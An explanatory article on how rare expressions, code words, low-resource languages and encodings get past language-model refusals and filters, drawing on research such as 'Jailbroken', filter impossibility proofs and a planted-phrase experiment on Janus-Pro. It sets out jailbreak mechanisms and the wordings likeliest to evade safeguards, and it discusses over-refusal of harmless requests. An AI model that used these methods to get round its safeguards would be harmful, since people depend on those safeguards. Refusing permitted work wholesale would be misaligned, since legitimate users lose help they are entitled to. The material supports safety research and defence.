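# Rare expressions and coded prompts that get past AI refusals

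## How providers withhold a capability and how unusual wording can reach it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and in some versions images, in response to a written request, called a prompt. Providers, the companies that develop these models and offer them to the public, train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or with breaking into computer systems. A model that declines a plainly worded request will sometimes answer the same request when it uses a rare synonym, a group's private slang, a language with few speakers or a cipher. To see why, it helps to know how a model acquires an ability and how its provider then tries to withhold it from users.

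### Training, refusal and filtering

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models lists the sources as publicly available material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic removes duplicates and filters the collection, but it is too large for staff to read in full. It includes slang, regional spellings, languages with few speakers and file formats, and the model learns some of each without anyone deciding to teach them.

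Refusal training comes after pretraining. The provider shows the model requests with better and worse responses, as rated by people or other models, and adjusts it towards the better ones. For a restricted request, the better response is to decline. These examples are far fewer and far less varied than the pretraining documents, so the model's abilities extend to inputs that its refusal training does not cover. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization.

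Refusal training and other safeguards produce a withheld capability, something a model can do but its provider has tried to stop it doing for users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations, have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. In a test on since-patched flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off built a full working attack in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 still has this ability, but it performs on such tasks only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, because on most interfaces Anthropic intercepts the requests and hands them to Opus 4.8.

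Providers do not rely on refusals alone, because models still fail to refuse some jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve. OpenAI also runs classifiers across the whole system, and it looks for misuse after the event and acts against it. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering of safeguards defence-in-depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* shows the usual picture of it, a row of Swiss cheese slices in which one slice covers the holes in another. The picture assumes that the layers have different weaknesses. If a provider has built every layer from plainly worded examples,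 an unusual wording may get past all of them.

A classifier here is a separate model that sorts traffic into permitted and blocked. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter has two stages. First, a lightweight detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. The probe escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model, and the filter uses both models' results to decide whether to block the conversation. Some filters read only the prompt or only the answer. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it, so it can detect a restricted subject in either one. Even if the prompt refers to the subject with an obscure word, the answer may describe it in plain language.

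Filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company writes rules for what is in and out of scope, develops training data from them, and trains the classifier on that data. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, with almost all biology queries blocked and accepted that many harmless questions would go to a weaker model. A later revision cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Refusal training can produce the same kind of mistake, over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a restricted one. The breadth of a filter matters a good deal when the wording is uncommon, because a filter that blocks all of biology only has to detect that a question is about biology, whereas a narrow one has to identify what the user wants to make.

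The last element is the interface. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a chat window or a programming interface (API). Wei and colleagues assume that users cannot see the weights or training data, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or rewrite earlier messages. An interface can also block prefilling, in which users write the first words of the model's reply. Under these restrictions, users control only the wording of their prompts.

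### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P, which asks for restricted behaviour, by submitting a modified version, P'. Their running example of P is a mild question about which tools will cut down a stop sign. The user may try one P' after another, choosing the next based on the last reply.

The three researchers sort the results into three classes. The model may refuse P', it may respond to P' with something on topic for P, or the outcome may be unclear because the model did not understand P' or wandered off the subject, as when a question about bombs brings back instructions for a bath bomb. The second class counts as a successful attack, so a jailbreak here is a changed prompt that gets an on-topic answer to a request the model has learned to refuse. A high success rate does not show that the answers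 are correct or complete, because the scheme does not score either. The researchers remark anecdotally that the answers often appeared informative and accurate, but they did not measure this.

Many jailbreaks change the situation around the request by asking the model to play a character or dictating how its reply must begin. Uncommon wording changes only how the request is expressed, and using it is not always an attack. Someone who writes in a minority language because it is their own hasn't modified an original prompt P, but the model receives the same prompt P' that it would from a user deliberately trying to avoid a refusal.

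### The kinds of uncommon wording

A rare expression refers to a restricted subject with wording that appears rarely in pretraining data and never in refusal training. A code word is a rare expression that a group uses to hide its meaning from outsiders. Most of the methods researchers have tested use rare expressions, code words, or one of three broader ways of rewording a request.

| Kind of wording | How a reader recovers the meaning | Harmless example |
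|---|---|---|
| Rare synonym | Knows the word | "pilfer" for "steal" |
| Code word | Has learned a group's convention | "code blue" for a cardiac arrest, over a hospital loudspeaker |
| Roundabout description | Infers it from context and shared knowledge | "passed away" for "died" |
| Little-used language or dialect | Knows the language or the script | "muerte" for "death", to a reader without Spanish |
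| Encoding | Applies a rule in reverse | Morse code, Pig Latin |

Research on social media, where users disguise sensitive words to get past moderation, offers a much finer classification. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) divide what they call indirect linguistic encoding into 11 classes and 33 sub-mechanisms, according to how a writer hides a meaning and a reader recovers it. They deliberately leave out the writer's purpose and the subject matter. To develop the classes, they alternated between existing theory and samples of posts until a final batch of 300 posts required no new class.

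Two of the taxonomy's classes correspond to code words. In conventional sign reassignment, an ordinary word or number takes on a new meaning by social agreement. In referential alias encoding, a substitute name refers to a particular person or organisation, as "The Rock" does to the actor Dwayne Johnson. Roundabout description covers the taxonomy's semantic circumlocution, as well as metaphor and metonymy (naming a thing by something associated with it). The taxonomy's formal encoding systems are encodings in the strict sense, with a defined and reversible rule. Respellings, sound-alikes, initials and emoji have their own classes. They are closer to encodings than to anything else in the table, though many depend on resemblance more than on a rule. Some coinages fit the table badly. For example, "covidiot", from "COVID" and "idiot", was not a synonym for anything until people began to use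 it. The taxonomy has no separate class for plain rare synonyms and dialects, which is reasonable because people who use them may not be disguising anything.

People also combine these mechanisms. Two annotators marked 1,737 coded expressions in 2,000 English-language posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and 257 of them (14.8%) used more than one mechanism. A provider that has trained its model against abbreviations and number codes may still not have covered an abbreviation written as numbers.

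The language row of the table covers several methods. *Minionese* (2026), a set of tests in 18 languages across four tiers of available resources, separates four ways of moving a request out of ordinary English: translating it, writing a language in a script that is not its usual one (transliteration), mixing languages within the request (code-switching), and using the stilted phrasing typical of translated text (translationese). A model may be safe against one of these and not another, so a claim such as "the model is safe in Swahili" is imprecise.

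A rare synonym or code word lets a user who knows it ask only about the thing it names, while a language or an encoding can carry any request. That makes a language or an encoding a candidate for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most restricted questions in a subject area. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it thought it was likely impossible to prevent them completely and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before people used them at scale.

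None of these wordings is evidence of bad intent. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that the same mechanisms that let marginalised people discuss sensitive subjects also let harmful actors evade moderation. A provider that blocked every coded or unfamiliar phrase would shut out both groups.

### Meanings from pretraining and meanings from the chat

Providers may find it more useful to sort expressions by where the model got their meaning than by the five kinds. The model may have learned an expression during pretraining, from pages where people used it. Or the user can supply the meaning in the conversation, either by announcing that one word will stand for another or by asking the model to devise a disguise that it will understand. Wei and colleagues include this last approach in their list of obfuscations.

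A user who invents a code has to define it before the model can follow it, and the provider's filter can read that definition too. A classifier that is given the whole conversation has all the text the model has. A user might spread the set-up over several conversations, which is one reason providers have begun to look beyond a single chat. OpenAI reports work on context that crosses conversations, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests.

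When a model learned an expression in pretraining, the prompt doesn't have to explain it, so there is no set-up to notice. The prompt can be short and grammatical, and a reader who does not know the expression will find it either meaningless or innocent. Standard encodings are an intermediate case. The model learned the rule in pretraining and needs no instruction, but an encoded string, unlike a common noun used as a code word, doesn't look like ordinary prose, so a filter can flag it as odd without decoding it.

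### The threat model

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they know and what they can do. In the one considered here, the user knows an expression that the model understands but the provider has never heard of. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) describe this threat model in *Modal Aphasia*, using the example of a provider that does not want its model to generate pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for worse material. The provider has trained the model to reject requests that mention feet or similar terms, and users can reach it only through an API. But the pretraining data contained a very rare expression for feet that the provider doesn't know about. The researchers had in mind online forums whose members discuss harmful topics in code. They tested the scenario by planting a rare expression in a small open model.

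A provider that has never heard of an expression may well have the pages on which it occurs, since it trained the model on them. But the provider does not know that this string of words, among trillions, refers to something it restricts. The expression is therefore missing from the refusal examples, the classifier's training data and the pre-release tests. Regression testing, in which a provider confirms that old jailbreaks no longer work, does not help directly either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes such tests, which cover jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

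A model can learn an expression only from text in its training data, and Anthropic states that its web crawler does not enter pages that require a password or a sign-in. A code word that never leaves a closed forum is therefore probably unknown to the model as well as to the provider, unless the forum's text arrives in another dataset. The dangerous expressions are public enough for a model to have learned them but obscure enough for the provider's staff to have missed them. How many exist is an empirical question that can't be answered by listing the ones already found.

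For harm to follow, four things must all happen.

1. The model understands the expression.
2. It does not refuse.
3. The filters miss the exchange.
4. The answer is useful for the harmful purpose.

The first two conditions often conflict. The less text there is in a language, the less likely it is that refusal training covered it, but the model will also understand and write it less well. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Wei and colleagues class a reply that misunderstands the prompt as "unclear", and such a reply helps nobody. The third condition depends on the answer as well as the prompt, because a filter that was never trained on the user's word may still detect the subject once the model begins to explain it. If the filter does fire, the user may get a reply from a weaker model, which affects the fourth condition.

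That fourth condition is much harder to meet for some harms than for others. A forbidden image takes only one response, whereas Anthropic's May 2025 threat model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons expected malicious users to need substantial guidance through dozens of queries over weeks if not months. A code word that unlocks one paragraph does little for such a user, who would still need wording that works for every other step. Anthropic observed in July 2026 that some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behaviour while others open up a wide range of harmful output, and that the industry had no agreed way to describe the difference. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a rubric that would score a jailbreak by the capability a user gains, how broad that gain is, how easily it can be turned into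 a weapon and how easily the jailbreak can be discovered.

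## Theory: why refusals cover less than abilities, and what filters cannot guarantee

### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that refusal training fails for two reasons. The first is competing objectives. A model also learns to follow instructions, and a prompt can make this conflict with refusing, for example by dictating how the reply must begin. The second is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend beyond what its refusal training covers. Rare expressions, little-used languages and encodings all rely mainly on the second.

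How far refusal training generalizes has to be tested. Developers had already reported that it carries over from one language to others, so a model does more than match prompts against the examples it saw. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they tested their explanation indirectly, by writing prompts that should get past refusals if it was right.

In one test they put 32 restricted requests into a standard computer encoding and asked for replies in the same encoding. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of them, which the researchers attributed to its inability to follow the encoding. GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI announced in the same month, gave no unclear responses. It refused 66% of the requests and answered 34%, whereas it answered 3% when the same requests were in plain English. GPT-4's ability to follow the encoding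 made it vulnerable to this attack, though it resisted role-play jailbreaks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Training against one kind of jailbreak did not carry over to the others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it answered 38% of the encoded requests.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, offer a statistical account of why an ability survives refusal training. They split a prompt into a concept (what it is about) and a query (how the user asks), and let an attacker change only the query. They prove that a model which fits its pretraining data well will reproduce the harmful material in that data when someone asks for it directly. They then assume that refusal training makes harmful answers less probable without removing them, and derive a lower bound on the chance that some query brings them back.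 This conclusion would not follow if training could erase the knowledge, but the assumption has some support, since other researchers had drawn harmful answers from refusal-trained models merely by changing how the software picks each next word. Wolf et al. (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a different approach to reach the similar result that some prompt can make a model behave badly as long as it has any chance of doing so.

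The first of these proofs also shows why a model may learn a rare expression poorly. If harmful prompts make up a share α of the pretraining distribution, the bound on the model's average error for those prompts is the bound for all prompts divided by α. The same calculation applies to any subset of the data. If the overall bound is 0.001, the bound for a subset that makes up 1% of the data is 0.1, which is still informative. For a subset that makes up one millionth of the data, the bound is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because this measure of error can't exceed 1. The model may still have learned the expression, but we can't infer that from its good performance on ordinary text.

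### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not close the gap, because they extend a model's abilities without ensuring that refusals extend equally far. For example, GPT-4 gave unclear responses to 62% of the requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might follow the cipher reliably. Each new ability like this adds another form of input for the provider to cover.

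"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they guard. A filter can't flag an encoded request that it can't decode, and a human reviewer may have the same trouble.

They present parity as probably necessary, but their own results suggest that it isn't sufficient. A safeguard has to treat a word as restricted as well as understand it. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and still answered a third of them. Similarly, a filter built from a copy of the main model would know the same rare expressions, but if the provider trained it only on plainly worded examples, it could have the same blind spots as the model's refusals.

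### The four conditions as a product

The chance that a given attempt meets all four conditions for harm in the threat model is:

**chance of harm = u(1 − r)mq**

Here u is the probability that the model understands the request, and r is the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. If the model understands and answers, m is the probability that the filters miss the exchange, and q is the probability that an answer they miss is useful for the harmful purpose. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the formula follows from the rules of probability without assuming that the steps are independent.

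The numbers in this table are invented to show how the factors can interact.

| Term for a restricted subject | u | r | m | q | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0009 (about 0.1%) |
| Uncommon | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.168 (about 17%) |
| Very rare | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.0081 (about 0.8%) |

The common term is safe because the model nearly always refuses and the filter catches most of what remains. The very rare term is fairly safe because the model seldom interprets it correctly, and answers badly when it does. The uncommon term is the most dangerous because the model interprets it well enough to help, but the safeguards cover it only partly.

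This peak depends on refusals and filters failing on terms that the model still understands. If the safeguards treated the uncommon term like the common one (r = 0.98, m = 0.05), the peak would disappear, because the uncommon term's chance of harm would fall to about 0.06%, below that of the common term. The peak can also move, which is the worry about scaling. If a more capable model understood the very rare term as well as the uncommon one (u = 0.80, q = 0.70), with r and m unchanged, the very rare term's chance of harm would rise from 0.8% to about 45%.

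If an unclear response counts as a failure to understand, the test of encoded requests gives rough real values for u and r. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, u was about 0.09, and for GPT-4 it was 1. For both models, r was about two thirds, so on these figures the whole difference between them came from understanding. But GPT-3.5 Turbo responded clearly to only about three of the 32 requests, far too few to estimate r reliably. The letter cipher gives GPT-4 a u of about 0.38 and an r of about 0.58. A model may also refuse a string because it looks odd, without understanding it.

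The formula can give the wrong result when its rates come from separate tests, because the safeguards may miss the same terms. Suppose refusal training covers five of ten uncommon terms, and the filter covers the same five. Tested separately, each safeguard misses half of the terms, and the same half gets past both. Multiplying the two miss rates would give only a quarter.

The chance of success over repeated attempts depends on whether the attempts are independent. If each try with the very rare term had an independent 0.8% chance of success, a hundred tries would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. But u = 0.05 might instead mean that the model has learned one such term in twenty and none of the others. Repeating a request would then help only if the model had learned the term, and the overall chance of success couldn't rise above 5%. A user who can switch between wordings does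 better than one who repeats a single wording. Wei and colleagues found that for every one of their 32 requests, at least one of 28 jailbreak methods worked on GPT-4.

### An impossibility theorem for output filters

A provider that can't raise r far enough may hope to bring m down to zero with a filter. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that no filter can do this by judging the meaning of outputs. They describe such a filter as a function f. Let S be the set of strings that the provider permits. If a string x is in S, then f(x) = x and the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise f replaces x with a permitted string, such as a statement that the model can't answer.

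The proof depends on a definition and an assumption. The definition, called the invariance of semantic censorship, concerns reversible transformations of text, such as ciphers. Let g be such a transformation, and let g⁻¹ be the transformation that undoes it. If a string x is forbidden and the user knows g⁻¹, then g(x) must be forbidden too, since the user can recover x from it. The assumption is that the model follows instructions well enough to output g(x) in place of x when a user explains g.

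They conclude that if the user has access to an arbitrary g⁻¹ unknown to the filter, then S is either empty or contains every string, so the provider must either forbid or permit all strings.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a model runs a treasure hunt and can output only NORTH, SOUTH, TEA or COFFEE. The provider forbids NORTH and SOUTH, which would reveal the treasure's location, and permits TEA and COFFEE.

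1. Assume that this rule is consistent, so that S contains TEA and COFFEE and nothing else.
2. Choose equally large groups of forbidden and permitted strings. Here they can be the two directions and the two drinks.
3. Pair them off with a code g that swaps NORTH with TEA and SOUTH with COFFEE.
4. By the assumption about instructions, the model can apply g. An output of TEA might therefore be NORTH in code.
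5. The user may know g⁻¹, so by invariance TEA is forbidden. The same goes for COFFEE.
6. But step 1 put both drinks in S, which is a contradiction.

If the provider forbids only NORTH, the groups contain one string each. A code that swaps NORTH with TEA rules out TEA, and two other codes rule out COFFEE and SOUTH. The same reasoning works for any finite set of strings if at least one is forbidden and at least one is permitted.

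### How much the proof establishes

Step 5 applies invariance, which requires that the user knows g⁻¹, but the proof shows only that the user might know it. Suppose again that NORTH and SOUTH are forbidden, and that the user knows just one code, which swaps NORTH with TEA. Invariance then forbids TEA but not COFFEE, so S contains one string and is neither empty nor complete. To empty S, the proof has to assume that the user knows every conceivable code. That assumption would forbid even a weather forecast, because two people could have agreed to use "light rain" as code for something harmful.

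A weaker conclusion still holds. A filter that checks only the output can't identify which code is in use, so it can't verify what the output means to the recipient. Glukhov and colleagues state this too, and note that an attacker usually doesn't know which strings the provider permits, and so could not design a code to match them exactly.

The theorem covers only filters that see outputs alone. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues might reply that users can choose any code, so every code is possible. But the user's explanation of the code is in the prompt, which these filters do not see. In *Position* (2024), a revised version of the argument, they accept that it does not apply to what they call global methods, which look at prompts and outputs together, as an exchange classifier does.

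Their case against filters on prompts is less direct. A user could explain the code by supplying a computer program, and no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour (Rice's theorem, 1953). They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A provider could also crudely block any prompt whose instructions its filter can't follow, but that would stop some harmless programming work.

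The theorem also requires certainty, so a filter fails if even one permitted string could carry a forbidden meaning, however unlikely. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that guaranteed verification may be too conservative a requirement. A provider that banned the word "tea" because one use in a million might be code would block too many harmless requests for the little harm it prevented.

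Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, limit how much forbidden information leaks on average rather than demanding certainty. They measure leakage using the probability an attacker assigns to the correct answer to a harmful question before and after using the model. Leakage is the later probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one. If an attacker facing a four-way choice goes from 0.25 to 0.5, the leakage is 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35. The provider sets a ceiling, ε, on the expected leakage.

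A model can stay under the ceiling by withholding answers at random. It answers with a probability equal to the ceiling ε divided by the worst leakage that any single prompt could cause. With a ceiling of 0.07 and a worst case of 0.35, it answers one question in five, so an honest user loses four fifths of the benefit. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any mechanism that keeps leakage below the ceiling can be very useful to honest users only if they want to learn something different from what the attacker wants, or if its answers steer the attacker towards permitted conclusions. Setting a ceiling replaces the choice between everything and nothing with a trade-off between safety and usefulness, which is much closer to the decision providers face.

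Unknown expressions remain a problem even for this approach, because the worst case covers every possible prompt, including those that use words the provider has never heard of. The provider doesn't know how much such a prompt could extract, so it can't calculate the ceiling properly.

### Why a known synonym is an easier case than a secret code

In an arbitrary code, any string can stand for any other. Even the four strings of the treasure hunt can be rearranged in 24 ways, and the number grows factorially with the number of strings. A dictionary doesn't help, because the meanings may have been agreed on only a minute earlier. A rare synonym, by contrast, already has a meaning established by use. Once a provider learns the word, it can add it to the refusal examples and the filter's training data, so that the word no longer helps the next user who tries it.

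The key to an invented code is in the conversation, whereas the key to an expression learned in pretraining is in the training data and the model's behaviour. The provider has access to both the data and the behaviour but may not know where to look. Searching for these expressions could be a very large task, but the theorem about secret codes does not show that it is impossible.

Code words made from ordinary vocabulary are harder to filter than rare synonyms, because the provider can't restrict the word without blocking its everyday use. The filter has to determine from context which meaning the user intends. Even so, the number of meanings in use is limited, and the answer often shows which one the model used.

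### Later limits on filters

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model sees it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no such defence can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. They checked the proofs by computer in the language Lean.

In the core argument, each prompt has a danger score, and any score below 0.5 counts as safe. The rewriter must leave alone prompts that score 0.49, 0.499, and so on up to the threshold. By continuity, it must also leave alone a prompt at exactly 0.5, which is not below the threshold. To show that prompts above the threshold get through as well, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises near the boundary faster than the rewriter can reduce it.

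The theorem leaves out most of the safeguards providers use. The researchers say it does not limit refusal training, blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters or human review. It also assumes continuity, which is a demanding assumption for language because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. A version for finite sets of prompts avoids that assumption, but it shows only that a fully safe rewriter must sometimes give different prompts the same rewrite, as any system already does when it sends the same refusal to two different requests. When a rewriter fails on a rare synonym, the most likely reason is that nobody trained it on the word.

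In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that some harmful prompts can get past any filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that the maker can produce quickly but that anyone else can open only through a long calculation whose steps must run one after another. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model for which harmful prompts can be written that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. Roughly, the harmful request is locked in a puzzle inside an innocent-looking prompt, and the model has time to open the puzzle but the filter does not.

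Ball, Gluch and colleagues designed the model in their proof to find and open hidden puzzles. In the 2025 version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they admitted that this behaviour may be contrived, but argued that security flaws that look artificial on paper have led to real losses, such as the more than $60 million taken in a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts. In the 2026 version, they add that an outside body imposing a filter can't see inside the model, so its filter has to work for every model, including an odd one. That is a fair point about outside regulators, but a provider filtering its own model needs protection only for that model.

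It is more realistic to assume that the filter is much weaker. Ball and colleagues point out that one of the largest open filters, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and that a very large filter would add delay and cost. In small experiments, encoded prompts usually got past two lightweight filters more often than plain prompts did. Later work by others used a related idea to get past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots.

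Their theorem on output filters holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But it concerns harm that neither the filter nor the model can check for, such as a business plan whose damage appears only after someone carries it out. They grant that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. An answer that explains a forbidden procedure in plain language is much closer to that easy case, whatever word the user typed to get it.

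Ball and colleagues conclude that a developer must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability. This resembles safety-capability parity, with computing resources in place of sophistication. Their proof shows that a much weaker filter fails for some model, but not that an equally strong one would succeed. It also doesn't cover rare expressions, which take a model no longer to read than common ones. A filter that misses a rare expression has enough computing time but lacks information about the expression. Even a filter as large as the main model can miss it without that information, whereas a small filter can catch it if someone has put it in the training data.

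## Controlled experiments on what refusal training learns

Researchers can study the effect of an unknown expression by inventing one, teaching it to a model, and then training the model to refuse only requests that use the ordinary word.

### A planted expression for feet

Aerni and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 on Janus-Pro, an open seven-billion-parameter model that generates text and images. They used feet as a stand-in for restricted material and chose the rare expression "secondary balance units", which relates vaguely to feet and returned fewer than ten Google results.

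Janus-Pro handles text and pictures as a single sequence of tokens, the small units a model reads and writes. It can therefore answer a request for a picture either by writing a refusal or by producing a marker that starts an image. The training had two stages.

1. The researchers taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when a prompt used the rare expression. They used 50 photographs, and for each one they added 32 unrelated pictures so that the model would not lose its ability to draw anything else.
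2. They then played the part of the provider. They trained the model on 110 requests for pictures of feet, including some with deliberate misspellings, and the correct response was always the same one-sentence refusal. Another 110 requests were harmless, and there the correct response was to agree and start a picture.

The second stage did not use the rare expression. Both stages adjusted only the language part of the model. The researchers ran the procedure three times with different random seeds, which control the randomness in training.

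To measure refusals, they sent each trained model two short requests with the ordinary word and two with the rare expression, 512 times each. Scoring was simple because every response was either the refusal sentence or the start of a picture. On average, the models refused 89% of requests with the ordinary word and 24% of those with the rare expression. The refusal gap, which is the first rate minus the second, was 65 percentage points. The models never refused a harmless request.

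In a separate test, the researchers made the models start a picture regardless of the request, and a second AI model judged whether the result clearly showed feet. The refusal training had changed whether Janus-Pro started a picture, but the models could still draw feet.

The set-up had no filter on the finished pictures, so the 24% figure measures refusal training alone, not a full set of safeguards.

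### The split between training runs

Two of the three trained models never refused the rare expression. The average was 24%, so the third must have refused it about 3 × 24 = 72% of the time (between 70.5% and 73.5%, allowing for rounding). Each rate comes from 1,024 requests, so sampling error could move the 72% by only a few points. The difference arose in training, although all three runs used the same data and settings.

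For a provider, this is worse than a steady 24% would be. All three models refused the ordinary word most of the time, so the tests a provider would think of running would not have identified the model that also covered the rare expression. Aerni and colleagues conclude that correct refusal here depends on chance. A provider could leave some expressions it knows out of refusal training and test the model on them, but the result would apply only to that model, and the provider would have to repeat the test each time it retrained.

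Three runs are also too few to show how often training turns out well. With one good run in three, a 95% confidence interval for the share of good runs extends from about 1% to 91%.

### Modal aphasia

Aerni and colleagues attribute the refusal gap to what they call modal aphasia, after aphasia, the medical term for losing the ability to produce or understand language. A model with modal aphasia can draw something accurately from memory but can't describe it in words. If Janus-Pro learned what "secondary balance units" look like but not that the phrase means feet, there would be no reason to expect refusal training on written requests for feet to change how it responds to the phrase.

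They first demonstrated the condition in ChatGPT-5. They asked it to reproduce nine famous film posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The descriptions failed 45% of the graders' requirements, while the pictures failed about 6%. The descriptions also contained invented characters and objects, which the pictures never did. A likely reason is that websites often show a film's title beside its poster but seldom beside a full description of the poster.

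Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how ChatGPT-5 was built, the researchers repeated the test on two open models, Janus-Pro and the smaller Harmon. They trained both models to draw 600 fictional people from their names. The models drew the right eye colour, hair and accessories far more often than they could state them, and their answers to multiple-choice questions about the same people were barely better than guesses. In another test, the models learned invented words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but it scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked which position a word meant. It also drew new combinations of the words correctly, so it had not just memorised pictures.

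*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. Researchers edited facts stored in models that handle both text and images. The edits took effect in up to about 92% of written answers, but the best score for generated pictures was 18.5%. Some of that gap may exist because facts are hard to draw, but the result fits the finding that training on text left Janus-Pro's pictures of feet intact.

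None of this shows that modal aphasia caused the refusal gap in the feet study. The rare expression was missing from the refusal examples, so ordinary mismatched generalization alone might explain the gap, and no arm of the study tests the two explanations separately. Wei and colleagues' encoded requests involved no pictures, and GPT-4 still answered a third of them.

The most useful addition to the experiment would be a copy of Janus-Pro that learned the expression only from written text. If it refused just as rarely, modal aphasia would not be needed to explain the gap. The researchers could also have asked the trained models in words what secondary balance units are, as they did for the invented names and words in their other experiments.

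The run with 72% refusals fits poorly with the modal aphasia account, since a model that could not connect the expression to its meaning in text should not have refused it. Perhaps the model did make that connection in this run, or the word "balance" was enough of a hint. The model may also have learned to refuse unfamiliar phrases in general. The harmless test requests could not reveal this because they named ordinary things such as a bench. Including a nonsense phrase with a harmless meaning would have tested for it.

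The experiment is best read as a demonstration that the threat model can occur. Its 24% is not an estimate of how commercial models behave, for several reasons:

- Janus-Pro is small, and larger models may connect a rare expression to its ordinary equivalent more reliably.
- The link was fresh and came from 50 pictures. An expression that a model picks up in pretraining would usually occur in sentences as well, which might tie it more closely to the ordinary word.
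- The provider's side of the experiment was weak. With 110 refusal examples and a single fixed reply, the models still accepted 11% of requests that used the plain word.

All three differences suggest a commercial model would have a smaller gap, but nobody has run the experiment at that scale. Aerni and colleagues raise a similar worry about filtering training images by caption, which would miss any image whose caption avoids the expected words.

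### Refusals that attach to harmless content

The feet study shows where refusals stopped but not which features of the 110 examples the models had learned to refuse. Two 2026 studies of text models investigate this using over-refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. The features that request shares with the refusal examples are clues to what the model learned to refuse.

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video may include the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that refusal training teaches models to refuse in response to these harmless phrases too, which they call refusal triggers.

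OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the triggers by rewriting the harmful requests in a refusal-training set, removing the harmful purpose and keeping the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became a question about how to get documents out of one "legally and securely". GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept the same things and actions but used different words. Level 2 could drop one of them. Level 3 could drop any number of them, which reduced the filing cabinet example to a general question about obtaining office documents.

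The researchers gave these harmless requests to two models before and after refusal training. One was a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little, and the other was the standard chat version of Llama 2. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused. In these runs, refusal examples had a weight of 0.2 in training, and examples of helpful answers had a weight of 0.8.

| Harmless request | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
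|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1: same content, new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2: one element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3: free to drop anything | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

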